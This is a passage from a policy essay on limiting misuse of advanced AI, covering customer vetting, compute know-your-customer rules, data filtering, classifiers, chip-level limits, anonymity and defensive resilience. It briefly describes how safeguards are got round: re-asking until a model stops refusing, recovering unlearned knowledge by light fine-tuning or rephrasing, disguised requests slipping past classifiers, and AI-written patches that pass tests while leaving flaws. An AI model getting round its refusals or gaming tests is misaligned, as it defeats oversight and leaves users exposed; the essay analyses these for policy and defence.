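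The replacement works because the companies host these models and can notice when a customer's work doesn't match the application, then cut the customer off mid-project. The same holds when a security firm uses OpenAI's models for a client. The firm works under conditions that can include logging and a defined scope, and OpenAI states that access stays with the firm.

The refusals also stay in place for everybody else. If OpenAI gave every user the Red model and relied on names and logs alone, it would be testing a much bolder idea. So far, the companies have shown that a supplier can lift a block for a chosen group and still keep some control over that group. Vetting therefore replaces the block for that group, while the service as a whole relies on both.

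### ID checks for ordinary users

Some people who never ask for hacking tools now have to show identification as well. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the triggers in general terms: trying to use certain capabilities, routine platform integrity checks, and other safety or legal measures. Users can't tell from this list which action will trigger a check. The check requires a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and it usually takes less than five minutes.

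Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view the records, for instance to handle an appeal, but says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems or use them to train models. It may have to hand over data in response to a valid legal demand. Because Persona stores the images and Anthropic stores the conversations, a thief could take less from either company, though a leak is still possible.

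Anthropic may ban an account after verification if the user is under 18, lives in an unsupported country or has repeatedly broken its rules. An ID can help with all three, since it shows an age and often a nationality or address, and a banned person can't get a new passport as easily as a new email address.

### Customers who rent computers

Someone who trains their own AI model avoids the account checks of OpenAI and Anthropic, but may still need to rent computers. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which cloud companies rent out by the hour. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government make cloud companies check the customers who rent these chips, much as banks check people who open accounts.

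Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time to leave ordinary customers unaffected. Above it, a cloud company would verify who the customer was, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Egan and Heim saw this as an improvement on export controls on chips, because a seller has little control over a chip once it has left the country, while a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer gets and stop the service at any time. They also wanted to close a gap in the export rules, which let foreign companies rent chips they couldn't buy.

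The US moved towards requiring identity checks and then stalled. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. The proposal rested on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 and another that President Biden signed in October 2023. The department hadn't finalised the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. In May 2025 the department warned cloud companies that they might need an export licence if they knew that a customer based in China or another country under a US arms embargo was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This is weaker than the proposed rule because it depends on what a company already knows and doesn't require the company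 to find out.

Even a complete version of the scheme would mainly identify organisations that build powerful models. Using a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so someone who rents one machine to run an open-weight model would probably stay below the threshold. The scheme could give governments early warning of a new capability but could do little about misuse once the capability had spread.

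### Who is responsible for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, such as booking travel or testing a network, with little supervision. When an agent contacts a website, the site's operator may be unable to tell who sent it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Alan Chan, Noam Kolt, Peter Wills and colleagues (2024) propose giving each running copy of a system an identifier, with information attached for anyone who has to deal with it. If an agent caused damage, the identifier would give investigators a starting point and help others find the right person to shut it down. They think the case for identifiers is strongest where an agent can have a large effect, for example by making payments.

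*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South, Samuele Marro, Thomas Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) describes how to link an AI agent to a person by extending the systems that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. One digital credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A bank could then check that a customer had authorised the agent to pay bills but not to take out a loan.

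These designs suit places where the other party, such as a bank, can refuse to deal with an agent that has no credentials. A company whose network is under attack doesn't get that choice, because the attacker never asks for permission. Agent identity can therefore protect transactions much better than it can stop break-ins, although it would make a legitimate agent that goes wrong easier to trace.

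### Objections and replies

Checking who a user is doesn't show what they intend to do. OpenAI wrote in May that wider access requires more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check helps with only the first. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and it asks organisations to attest to their own security controls. A dishonest applicant could lie about both. An honest firm could also have a dishonest tester among its 75 approved users.

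Supporters can reply that vetting can help without establishing what each applicant intends. It favours people with a public record and a business to lose, and monitoring gives the company another chance to catch criminals who get through. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten are criminals. A check that stops nine of them leaves one criminal for the monitoring to find instead of ten. That could be good enough for ordinary hacking, though it assumes that criminals apply under names that can be traced to them. The example also leaves open whether the resulting records deter anyone.

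Nobody outside the companies can replace these invented numbers with real ones. The help pages for the two programmes don't give the number of applications, the share that succeed or the number of verified users caught misusing their access. The nearest figure is Glasswing's membership, which was about 200 firms in June 2026, including Apple, Google and Nvidia. The 129,000 vulnerabilities are a measure of the benefit, but there is no published count of the harm.

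Vetting also shuts out people who would do good work. Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tiers of either programme, and established firms can more easily produce the evidence Anthropic prefers. Anthropic's lowest tier does accept individuals on a paid plan, and it aims to answer in two days. Van de Meer got into an older version of the programme using a personal blog and public profiles as evidence. Someone with a public track record can meet that standard fairly easily, but a talented beginner may not have one.

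Foreign researchers face another problem, because governments can decide who counts as trustworthy. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Newsday. Anthropic said it disabled both models for all customers to comply, KIRO 7 reports. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, one affected customer warned that such a blunt restriction could slow the repair of flaws and push people towards less transparent workarounds. Two weeks later the government allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again, though Fatimah (2026) noted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which ones the government would choose. Fable 5 later became available to everyone again, but Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations that the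 federal government had approved.

Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad. Its criteria still cover much more than the applicant's honesty. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These are sensible worries about where a capability might end up, but they mean a researcher can be denied access because of a government they don't control.

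The companies thus become gatekeepers for a skill that much of the economy needs to protect itself. They can answer that they already were, since they decide what their models refuse, and that vetting at least gives people a way past the block. This is true, but the same company controls both the block and the way past it. An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

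## The case for keeping the power itself hard to get

A company that vets its customers can approve the wrong person, and a surveillance system can miss a dangerous one. Technical control avoids both mistakes because nobody has to judge people. It works even on the minority who can't be deterred, because it takes away the means to do harm, whatever the motive. It can also spare everyone else from surveillance.

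Nuclear weapons are the best evidence for this view. Secrecy about how to build them did not last long. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima, and Bostrom thinks it would have needed only another year or two without its spies. But plutonium and enriched uranium are still scarce, and more than eighty years after Hiroshima only nine states have nuclear weapons.

A surveillance system has to catch each attacker separately, so 8,000 attackers give it 8,000 chances to fail. A barrier stops all of them as long as it holds, but if it breaks, it may break for everyone at once, as happens when somebody publishes a secret file. So it matters a great deal how hard each barrier is to break and how long it is likely to last.

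### Withholding a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor and ban users, improve its safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently. Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, but sometimes they don't need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

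Withholding the weights has drawbacks. People can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on a version that no company can change or switch off. Some safety research also requires the weights, including some of AISI's own.

Keeping a dangerous model private also works only if nobody steals the weights and nobody else publishes a similar model. A company can make theft harder by guarding its computers and limiting which staff can copy the files, but it can't do much about a competitor. If another developer publishes an equally capable model four months later, the first developer's restraint has delayed public access by four months.

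### Removing dangerous knowledge from training

A developer who wants to publish a model can try to leave the dangerous knowledge out of it, usually by filtering the relevant material out of the training data.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is more robust than training a finished model to withhold it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, describes the view that refusal training is often only a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Unlearning, another approach, tries to erase specific knowledge after training. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), people can often recover that knowledge by training the model a little more, sometimes on unrelated material, or just by rephrasing the question.

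*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether filtering a model's training data can withstand a deliberate attack. The researchers removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The models still resisted the attack after 10,000 training steps, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

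This is an encouraging result, but the attack was cheap. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per weight per token:

6 × 6.9 billion weights × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One modern AI chip can do that in less than a day. A well-funded group could afford thousands of times as much, if it could find enough suitable text.

Later work suggests that developers can make the attack harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a model on filtered text and, at intervals, adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. To bring a billion-weight model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

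Filtering requires finding the dangerous material, which is difficult in a collection too large for people to read. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most leading developers already do some basic filtering, but that unwanted passages often appear inside harmless documents. Discarding whole documents therefore loses useful text. The approach in *Beyond Data Filtering* is to steer dangerous knowledge into a known part of the model during training and then delete that part. An earlier method of this kind still worked when only half of the harmful examples had been labeled, whereas ordinary filtering fails under that condition.

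Developers of biological models already rely on filtering their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Because virus genomes are easy to recognise, developers can remove them easily, but an attacker who has copies also knows exactly which data to put back.

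Hacking is harder to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model developed from its earlier Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting security flaws. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of trial-and-error learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts.

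In the test, each model tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

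The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Anyone can now download a model that solves four in five of these tasks. Moonshot aimed only to avoid advancing the limits of hacking ability with an open release. On its own test it succeeded, since the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. Such restraint protects the public only if other developers show it too.

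The difference from *Deep Ignorance* is partly that Moonshot made its cuts in the later stages of training, when the model already knew a great deal about software. But the subject matters at least as much. A model can be useful to nearly everyone without knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but a model that can repair code also knows a lot about how to break it. Filtering is therefore more promising for biology than for hacking. In both fields, a user can still give the model documents that contain some of what it never learned.

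### Blocking requests and screening orders

When a company runs the model itself, it can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and use classifiers to block dangerous requests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes classifiers that check the user's request and the model's answer, and others that examine the model's internal activity. These classifiers can catch requests that the model fails to refuse. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse about one forbidden hacking request in twelve. If a classifier also missed one in twelve, and its mistakes were unrelated to the model's, about one request in 144 would get through. The mistakes are probably related, because a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the classifier.

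An attacker can keep trying, so a classifier works best if the company notices repeated attempts and closes the account. The classifier also blocks defenders' work unless the company exempts users it has verified.

Companies that make DNA to order can apply a similar check to a physical product. A customer sends a genetic sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and the company can compare it with the sequences of known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins before building the molecule. This comparison is a technical control because a match stops the order no matter who placed it. The company can also check the customer, which is an identity requirement.

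Sequence screening and customer screening compensate for each other's weaknesses. Sequence screening can stop an attacker who passes every identity check, and customer screening lets a vaccine laboratory obtain a sequence that the company would refuse to sell to a stranger. Neither helps much if an attacker can divide an order among companies that don't share order records, or buy a machine to make DNA at home. Bostrom's proposal to leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored firms would make both tactics harder. He also suggests licences to discourage amateur experiments with biology.

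The US government has used research funding to encourage screening. A White House framework from 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. A rule tied to federal funding doesn't stop someone from using their own money to buy from a company that doesn't screen.

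### Limits built into chips

Governments could also try to control the computers that train the most capable models. These computers need advanced chips that only a few companies can make, so limits could be built into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware and compares three designs for a meter that counts a chip's calculations.

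One design spreads thousands of tiny locks across the chip. Each lock has an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the owner needs a new licence when it runs out. Ten thousand of these locks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Another design puts a guard processor inside a tamper-proof case to check everything that enters or leaves the chip. This design is easier to protect physically, but an attacker would have to defeat only one thing, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the guard would slow the chip. The cheapest design uses counters that Nvidia's chips already contain, but engineers built them to find faults, and a determined owner could interfere with them through the chip's internal software.

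None of this is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would then need four more years to become widespread enough. If manufacturers had started in April 2026, when Ansari was writing, the chips would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. By then, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in so few companies.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic about one version of the guard processor. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years, then attach it to existing chips. They also describe a simpler limit, in which a group of 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry text answers to users, but not the much larger volume of data that many groups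 must exchange to train a big model together.

Like identity checks on people who rent computers, these limits mostly affect training new models, not using finished ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists a stricter option of making chips that run only approved models. This would be a real barrier to misusing a published model, but only on the new chips, and somebody would have to decide which models to approve.

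### How long a barrier lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long withholding weights delays wider access to a capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model's release date with the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. Several major open-weight releases were two to six months behind at launch.

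When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind the closed models. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags start from the closed models' public release, and the developers of those models may have had equally good private models earlier.

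The lag in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. In mid-2026, AISI found that the strongest open-weight models it tested performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a different set of tests in October and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. Because the tests differ, it is hard to say whether the gap is still shrinking, but neither result suggests that withholding weights keeps a hacking ability scarce for years.

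A capability also gets cheaper as it spreads. AISI compared the cost of open and closed models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, or about one forty-fifth as much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best AI systems within a year, after which a user doesn't need to rent anything.

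The makers of the Firefox browser publish some security fixes before the corrected version reaches users, and each fix contains clues about the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, used such fixes to write working exploits for six releases. Each cost roughly $1,000, so money is no longer much of a barrier to this particular attack.

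### What a few months are worth

Supporters of technical control can accept all this and still argue that delay is valuable. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when somebody discovers the dangerous method and closing when protection becomes reasonably affordable. A technical barrier therefore only has to last until the vulnerability closes.

AISI makes a similar argument about the open-weight lag, which it calls "preparation time". Defenders with access to the strongest closed models have a chance to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, the public would get an open-weight equivalent between August and November. GPT-6 Astra, which later broke into AISI's hardened network, was already available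 in October, so with the same lag its equivalent would arrive by about May 2027. AISI warns that past lags don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps, so these dates are only a guide for planning.

A delay of a few months helps some defenders much more than others. A software company can often fix a flaw in a program such as a browser within weeks, though its customers may take longer to install the fix. A hospital may need years to replace old equipment that nobody can update, and a country may need years to build vaccine factories to prepare for a new pathogen.

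The delay does little good unless people use it to build defences, and it also holds back defenders who don't have access to the closed models. Moonshot argues that open models help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. This is a fair point, but it supports a short delay rather than no delay. It makes sense to let defenders start first, because they have to find and repair many flaws, while an attacker needs only one that is left unrepaired.

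### How much watching technical control needs

Technical control also requires surveillance. A government that restricts chips has to know where they are, and one that bans dangerous research has to look for secret laboratories. But the amount of surveillance required varies enormously.

| Barrier | What somebody has to watch |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The developer's own data |
| Withheld weights | The developer's own computers and staff |
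| Blocking classifiers | Every request to the model |
| DNA sequence screening | Every order, and the customers whose orders match |
| Chip limits | The location of chips, and sometimes their use |
| A ban on frontier research | Researchers, companies and possible secret projects |

Classifiers are both a technical control and a form of mass surveillance, because they block a request regardless of who sends it but must scan everyone's requests to do so. The intrusion is much smaller if the software checks each message without storing it than if the company keeps a record that employees can read. DNA screening involves the same kind of check, but far fewer people order DNA than discuss private matters with an AI model.

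Chip checks can work without monitoring people's conversations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten ways of enforcing export rules. One measures how quickly a chip answers trusted servers in known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a fast enough answer shows that the chip is near the server. The paper rates this method as highly effective and not invasive, though it can't track a chip that is still in a warehouse or on a ship.

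Physical inspections are more intrusive, and smugglers can fool inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment that had already left. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Scher and Thiergart would still rather track chips from the factory than search the world for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and such data centres may be hard to find.

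A ban on frontier AI research would require much more monitoring. Scher considers 28 measures, including intelligence gathering, search warrants, interviews, auditors inside companies and software that monitors employees' work computers. But the measures aimed at individuals would focus on people with rare skills. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers. Even 80,000 would be one in 100,000 people worldwide, while Bostrom's panopticon would have to cover nearly everybody.

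That advantage could shrink. About half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models, took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Researchers usually need many more chips to check that an idea works at full scale, which makes their work easier to detect. But if the necessary skills became common, the number of people to watch could approach Scher's upper figure of tens of millions, which includes every software engineer. AI systems may also come to do most of the research. They are easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, though people would object less to constant monitoring of a machine.

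The amount of surveillance needed to control a dangerous power depends on how scarce the controlled ingredient is. Governments can track plutonium without watching the public, and they could probably do the same with large collections of advanced chips. If a dangerous model runs on a home computer, chip controls would have to cover the computers in people's homes, and enforcing them could take almost as much surveillance as watching the users directly.

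## The case for anonymity and stronger defences

A society can protect the possible targets of an attack, as well as control a dangerous tool or watch the people who use it. Repairing a flaw in a browser, for example, is a technical control on the target, and it stops every attacker who relied on that flaw without anyone having to identify them.

People who want to protect anonymity and people who want stronger defences are mostly different people with different worries, but their arguments complement each other, because better defences give a society less reason to make everyone identify themselves.

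### Who needs to be anonymous

A dissident may fear prison, and a whistleblower may fear losing a job. A woman who has left a violent husband may not want him to find her. Many other people want to ask about a disease or a debt without anyone they know finding out. What they write may be true and harmless, but they could still suffer if the wrong person learned who wrote it.

The best-known American case is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre was campaigning against a proposed school tax in Ohio, and some of her leaflets left off her name, though state law required it. According to a summary by the FEC, the US agency that oversees campaign finance, she carried on after learning of the law, and the state fined her $100. Ohio's highest court upheld the fine, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned it, describing anonymity as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority"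 and unsigned pamphlets as part of an honourable tradition of dissent.

The decision is narrower than that language suggests. The Court objected to the Ohio law's breadth, since it covered true leaflets as well as false ones, private individuals as well as candidates, and leaflets handed out months before a vote. A more limited law might survive. Scalia (1995), dissenting in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, pointed out that every state except California had some law of this kind. Such laws have a reasonable purpose, because an author who signs a leaflet can be held responsible for lies in it.

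Twenty years later, Kaye (2015), the United Nations' expert on free expression, applied similar reasoning to the internet in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*. He concluded that encryption and anonymity let people exercise their rights to hold and express opinions, and therefore deserve strong protection. Privacy International's *Encryption and Anonymity create “a zone of privacy online”* highlights Kaye's warning that blanket restrictions on online privacy break human rights norms. Such restrictions would include a rule that everyone must identify themselves before using the internet, but not an order to identify one suspect.

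### The right and the norm

A legal right to anonymity mainly limits what a government can demand. McIntyre could leave her name off a leaflet, but the ruling didn't require a printer to serve her without asking who she was. Similarly, an American AI company can choose to ask its customers for a passport without violating that right.

Whether people can do ordinary things anonymously therefore depends largely on a social norm of not asking for names. A volunteer on a crisis line doesn't insist on a caller's real name, and many online forums accept any username that isn't taken. This norm can disappear without a change in the law if enough companies start asking for names. A government can also override it, as South Korea did when it made large websites verify commenters' identities.

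The norm has always had exceptions. Few people object when a laboratory supplier asks who wants a dangerous virus. AI models are harder to classify because the same model can act as both a library and a set of specialist tools. Someone who asks a model about a worrying symptom is doing something people have long been able to do privately, while someone who has it write attack code is more like the laboratory supplier's customer. The norm therefore allows for identity checks on advanced hacking tools, but it counts against checking everyone who wants to talk to a model.

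### AI and pseudonymous writing

A norm of not asking for names protects people only if their names are hard to work out. In 2026 several research groups found that AI models can often link pseudonymous writing to the person who wrote it.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the direct identifiers and gave an AI agent with web access a description of each user. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. These users hadn't been trying to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most. The agent also correctly named about nine of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed, though the researchers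 couldn't fully verify those matches.

A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but might have needed hours for each person. The time required used to protect ordinary people, because hardly anybody would spend that long unmasking a stranger on a forum. Lermen and colleagues conclude that this "practical obscurity" no longer exists.

The newest models sometimes don't need to search the web. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (August 2026) criticised earlier tests as unreliable, partly because a model might have seen the test material during training.

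*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. One of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, did this part of the work alone so that nobody else saw the reviews. Given a single review and no other help, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author 55 per cent of the time.

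The risk varies widely with how much a person has posted. Fable 5.2 matched 31 per cent of recent comments on Reddit, a large discussion site, to the right username. The figure was 69 per cent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 per cent for those who hadn't posted there. This matters to anyone who keeps a second account for something sensitive, even though a username isn't a legal name. The model's more confident guesses also tend to be right. On recent public texts, guesses with a reported confidence of at least 25 per cent were correct 87 per cent of the time.

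Writing more makes a person easier to identify. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) cites a test on Reddit in which a program's top eight guesses included the true author 2 per cent of the time with one comment and 93 per cent of the time with 16.

People's conversations with AI models can also reveal who they are. Some services pass a customer's questions to an AI company without revealing who sent them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company could still recognise its former customers from what they wrote. It could link at least one conversation to the right person for 50 to 75 per cent of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10 per cent of general users. These results allowed false matches for up to 10 per cent of people the company had never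 seen.

Disguising the text helps only sometimes. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting made almost no difference, but Desai and colleagues found that when an AI model rewrote Reddit comments, the share of writers Claude Opus 5.5 identified fell from 17 to 10 per cent. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models that have already learned from them. AI companies could train their models to refuse to identify anonymous writers, but in these tests the models refused fewer than 2 per cent of requests. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies could block such attempts reliably, because each step looks like ordinary searching or summarising. They also suggest that companies monitor how people use their models, which would mean watching AI users to protect everyone else's anonymity.

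A norm of anonymity now has to forbid working out who somebody is, as well as asking. People can follow such a norm, just as most people don't read a diary left on a table, and employers or journal editors could make it a formal rule. It won't restrain a hostile government or a stalker. Identifying people from their writing is also not much use as a replacement for identity checks, since it works best on people who write a lot in public, and an attacker may write very little.

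### Why harden the targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why a barrier around a particular ability tends to weaken. She distinguishes the most advanced models, which keep getting more expensive to train, from any fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper every year. A government could perhaps control who builds the next most advanced model, but an attacker who wants to hack a power grid needs only a model good enough for that task.

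Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner's alternative is to use the delay before an ability spreads to prepare for it. She calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", and AISI calls it "preparation time". Defenders could help power and water companies improve their security, build new defensive software with the best models, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biology, Toner suggests disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and drugs and vaccines that work against many viruses. She supports keeping the strongest models private for a while because this lengthens the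 buffer, but opposes trying to contain an ability forever.

Toner described the lag before open equivalents appeared as "months or years". In hacking, the lag measured in 2026 was at the short end of that range. This strengthens her argument that containment won't last, but leaves less time to carry out her plan.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI, and that drastic controls would make matters worse. A summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) lists four kinds of measure they have in mind:

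- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and political capacity that good defences require
- taking steps that would help however AI develops
- taking steps that make sense if AI stays under human control

Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. They admit that governments have been slow to fund resilience, and warn that further delay may force governments into harsher, less effective measures. Downes, an education researcher who summarised the argument, notes the main objection, that resilience requires action from far more people and organisations than nonproliferation does. A government can, for example, regulate five AI companies much more easily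 than it can improve security at every hospital.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses more on which technologies people should build. He calls his philosophy "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants technology to advance quickly, with more effort going into tools that protect people than into tools that can harm them. Decentralisation matters here because a defence run from one centre could itself become a means of control.

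Buterin's 2025 essay also included two proposals that rely less on defence. Coinlive reports that these were to make the users, providers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and to create a way to impose a global "soft pause" through industrial AI hardware. The second is a technical control on the tool. So Buterin, like Toner, would use some restrictions to give defenders more time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already described adaptation as a complement to restrictions, which they expected to become less practical as the number of developers grew.

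### Whether repairs keep pace

Computer security is a good test of this argument because defenders had a head start and could measure how they used it. Anthropic has used its models to search open-source software for flaws since before Project Glasswing began, and it publishes a running count of what it finds. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the entries by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

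The figure of 217 is too low as a count of repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which shows that maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws. Only 217 of those had the status "fixed" in the public list. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and repaired in their own products.

Even with the higher number, the backlog is growing. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

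| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no new reports arrived. These figures probably make the backlog look worse than it is, because many of the reports are recent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that more than 60 per cent of the entries in the public list had appeared since early September, which gave maintainers less than two months to deal with them.

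Some of the reports are also wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined or published by early November, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Each false report takes time that a volunteer could have spent on a real one.

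The main shortage is of people to check flaws, report them and get repairs to users. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* explains that this work still depends on humans, while finding flaws has become far easier. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) counted over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. By November the number of possible flaws had risen to 37,966.

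AI could eventually do more of the repairs, but the evidence from earlier in 2026 is discouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws. The models rarely blocked every route of attack without changing how the software behaved, and some of their repairs passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. Stronger models have come out since, so this result may be out of date.

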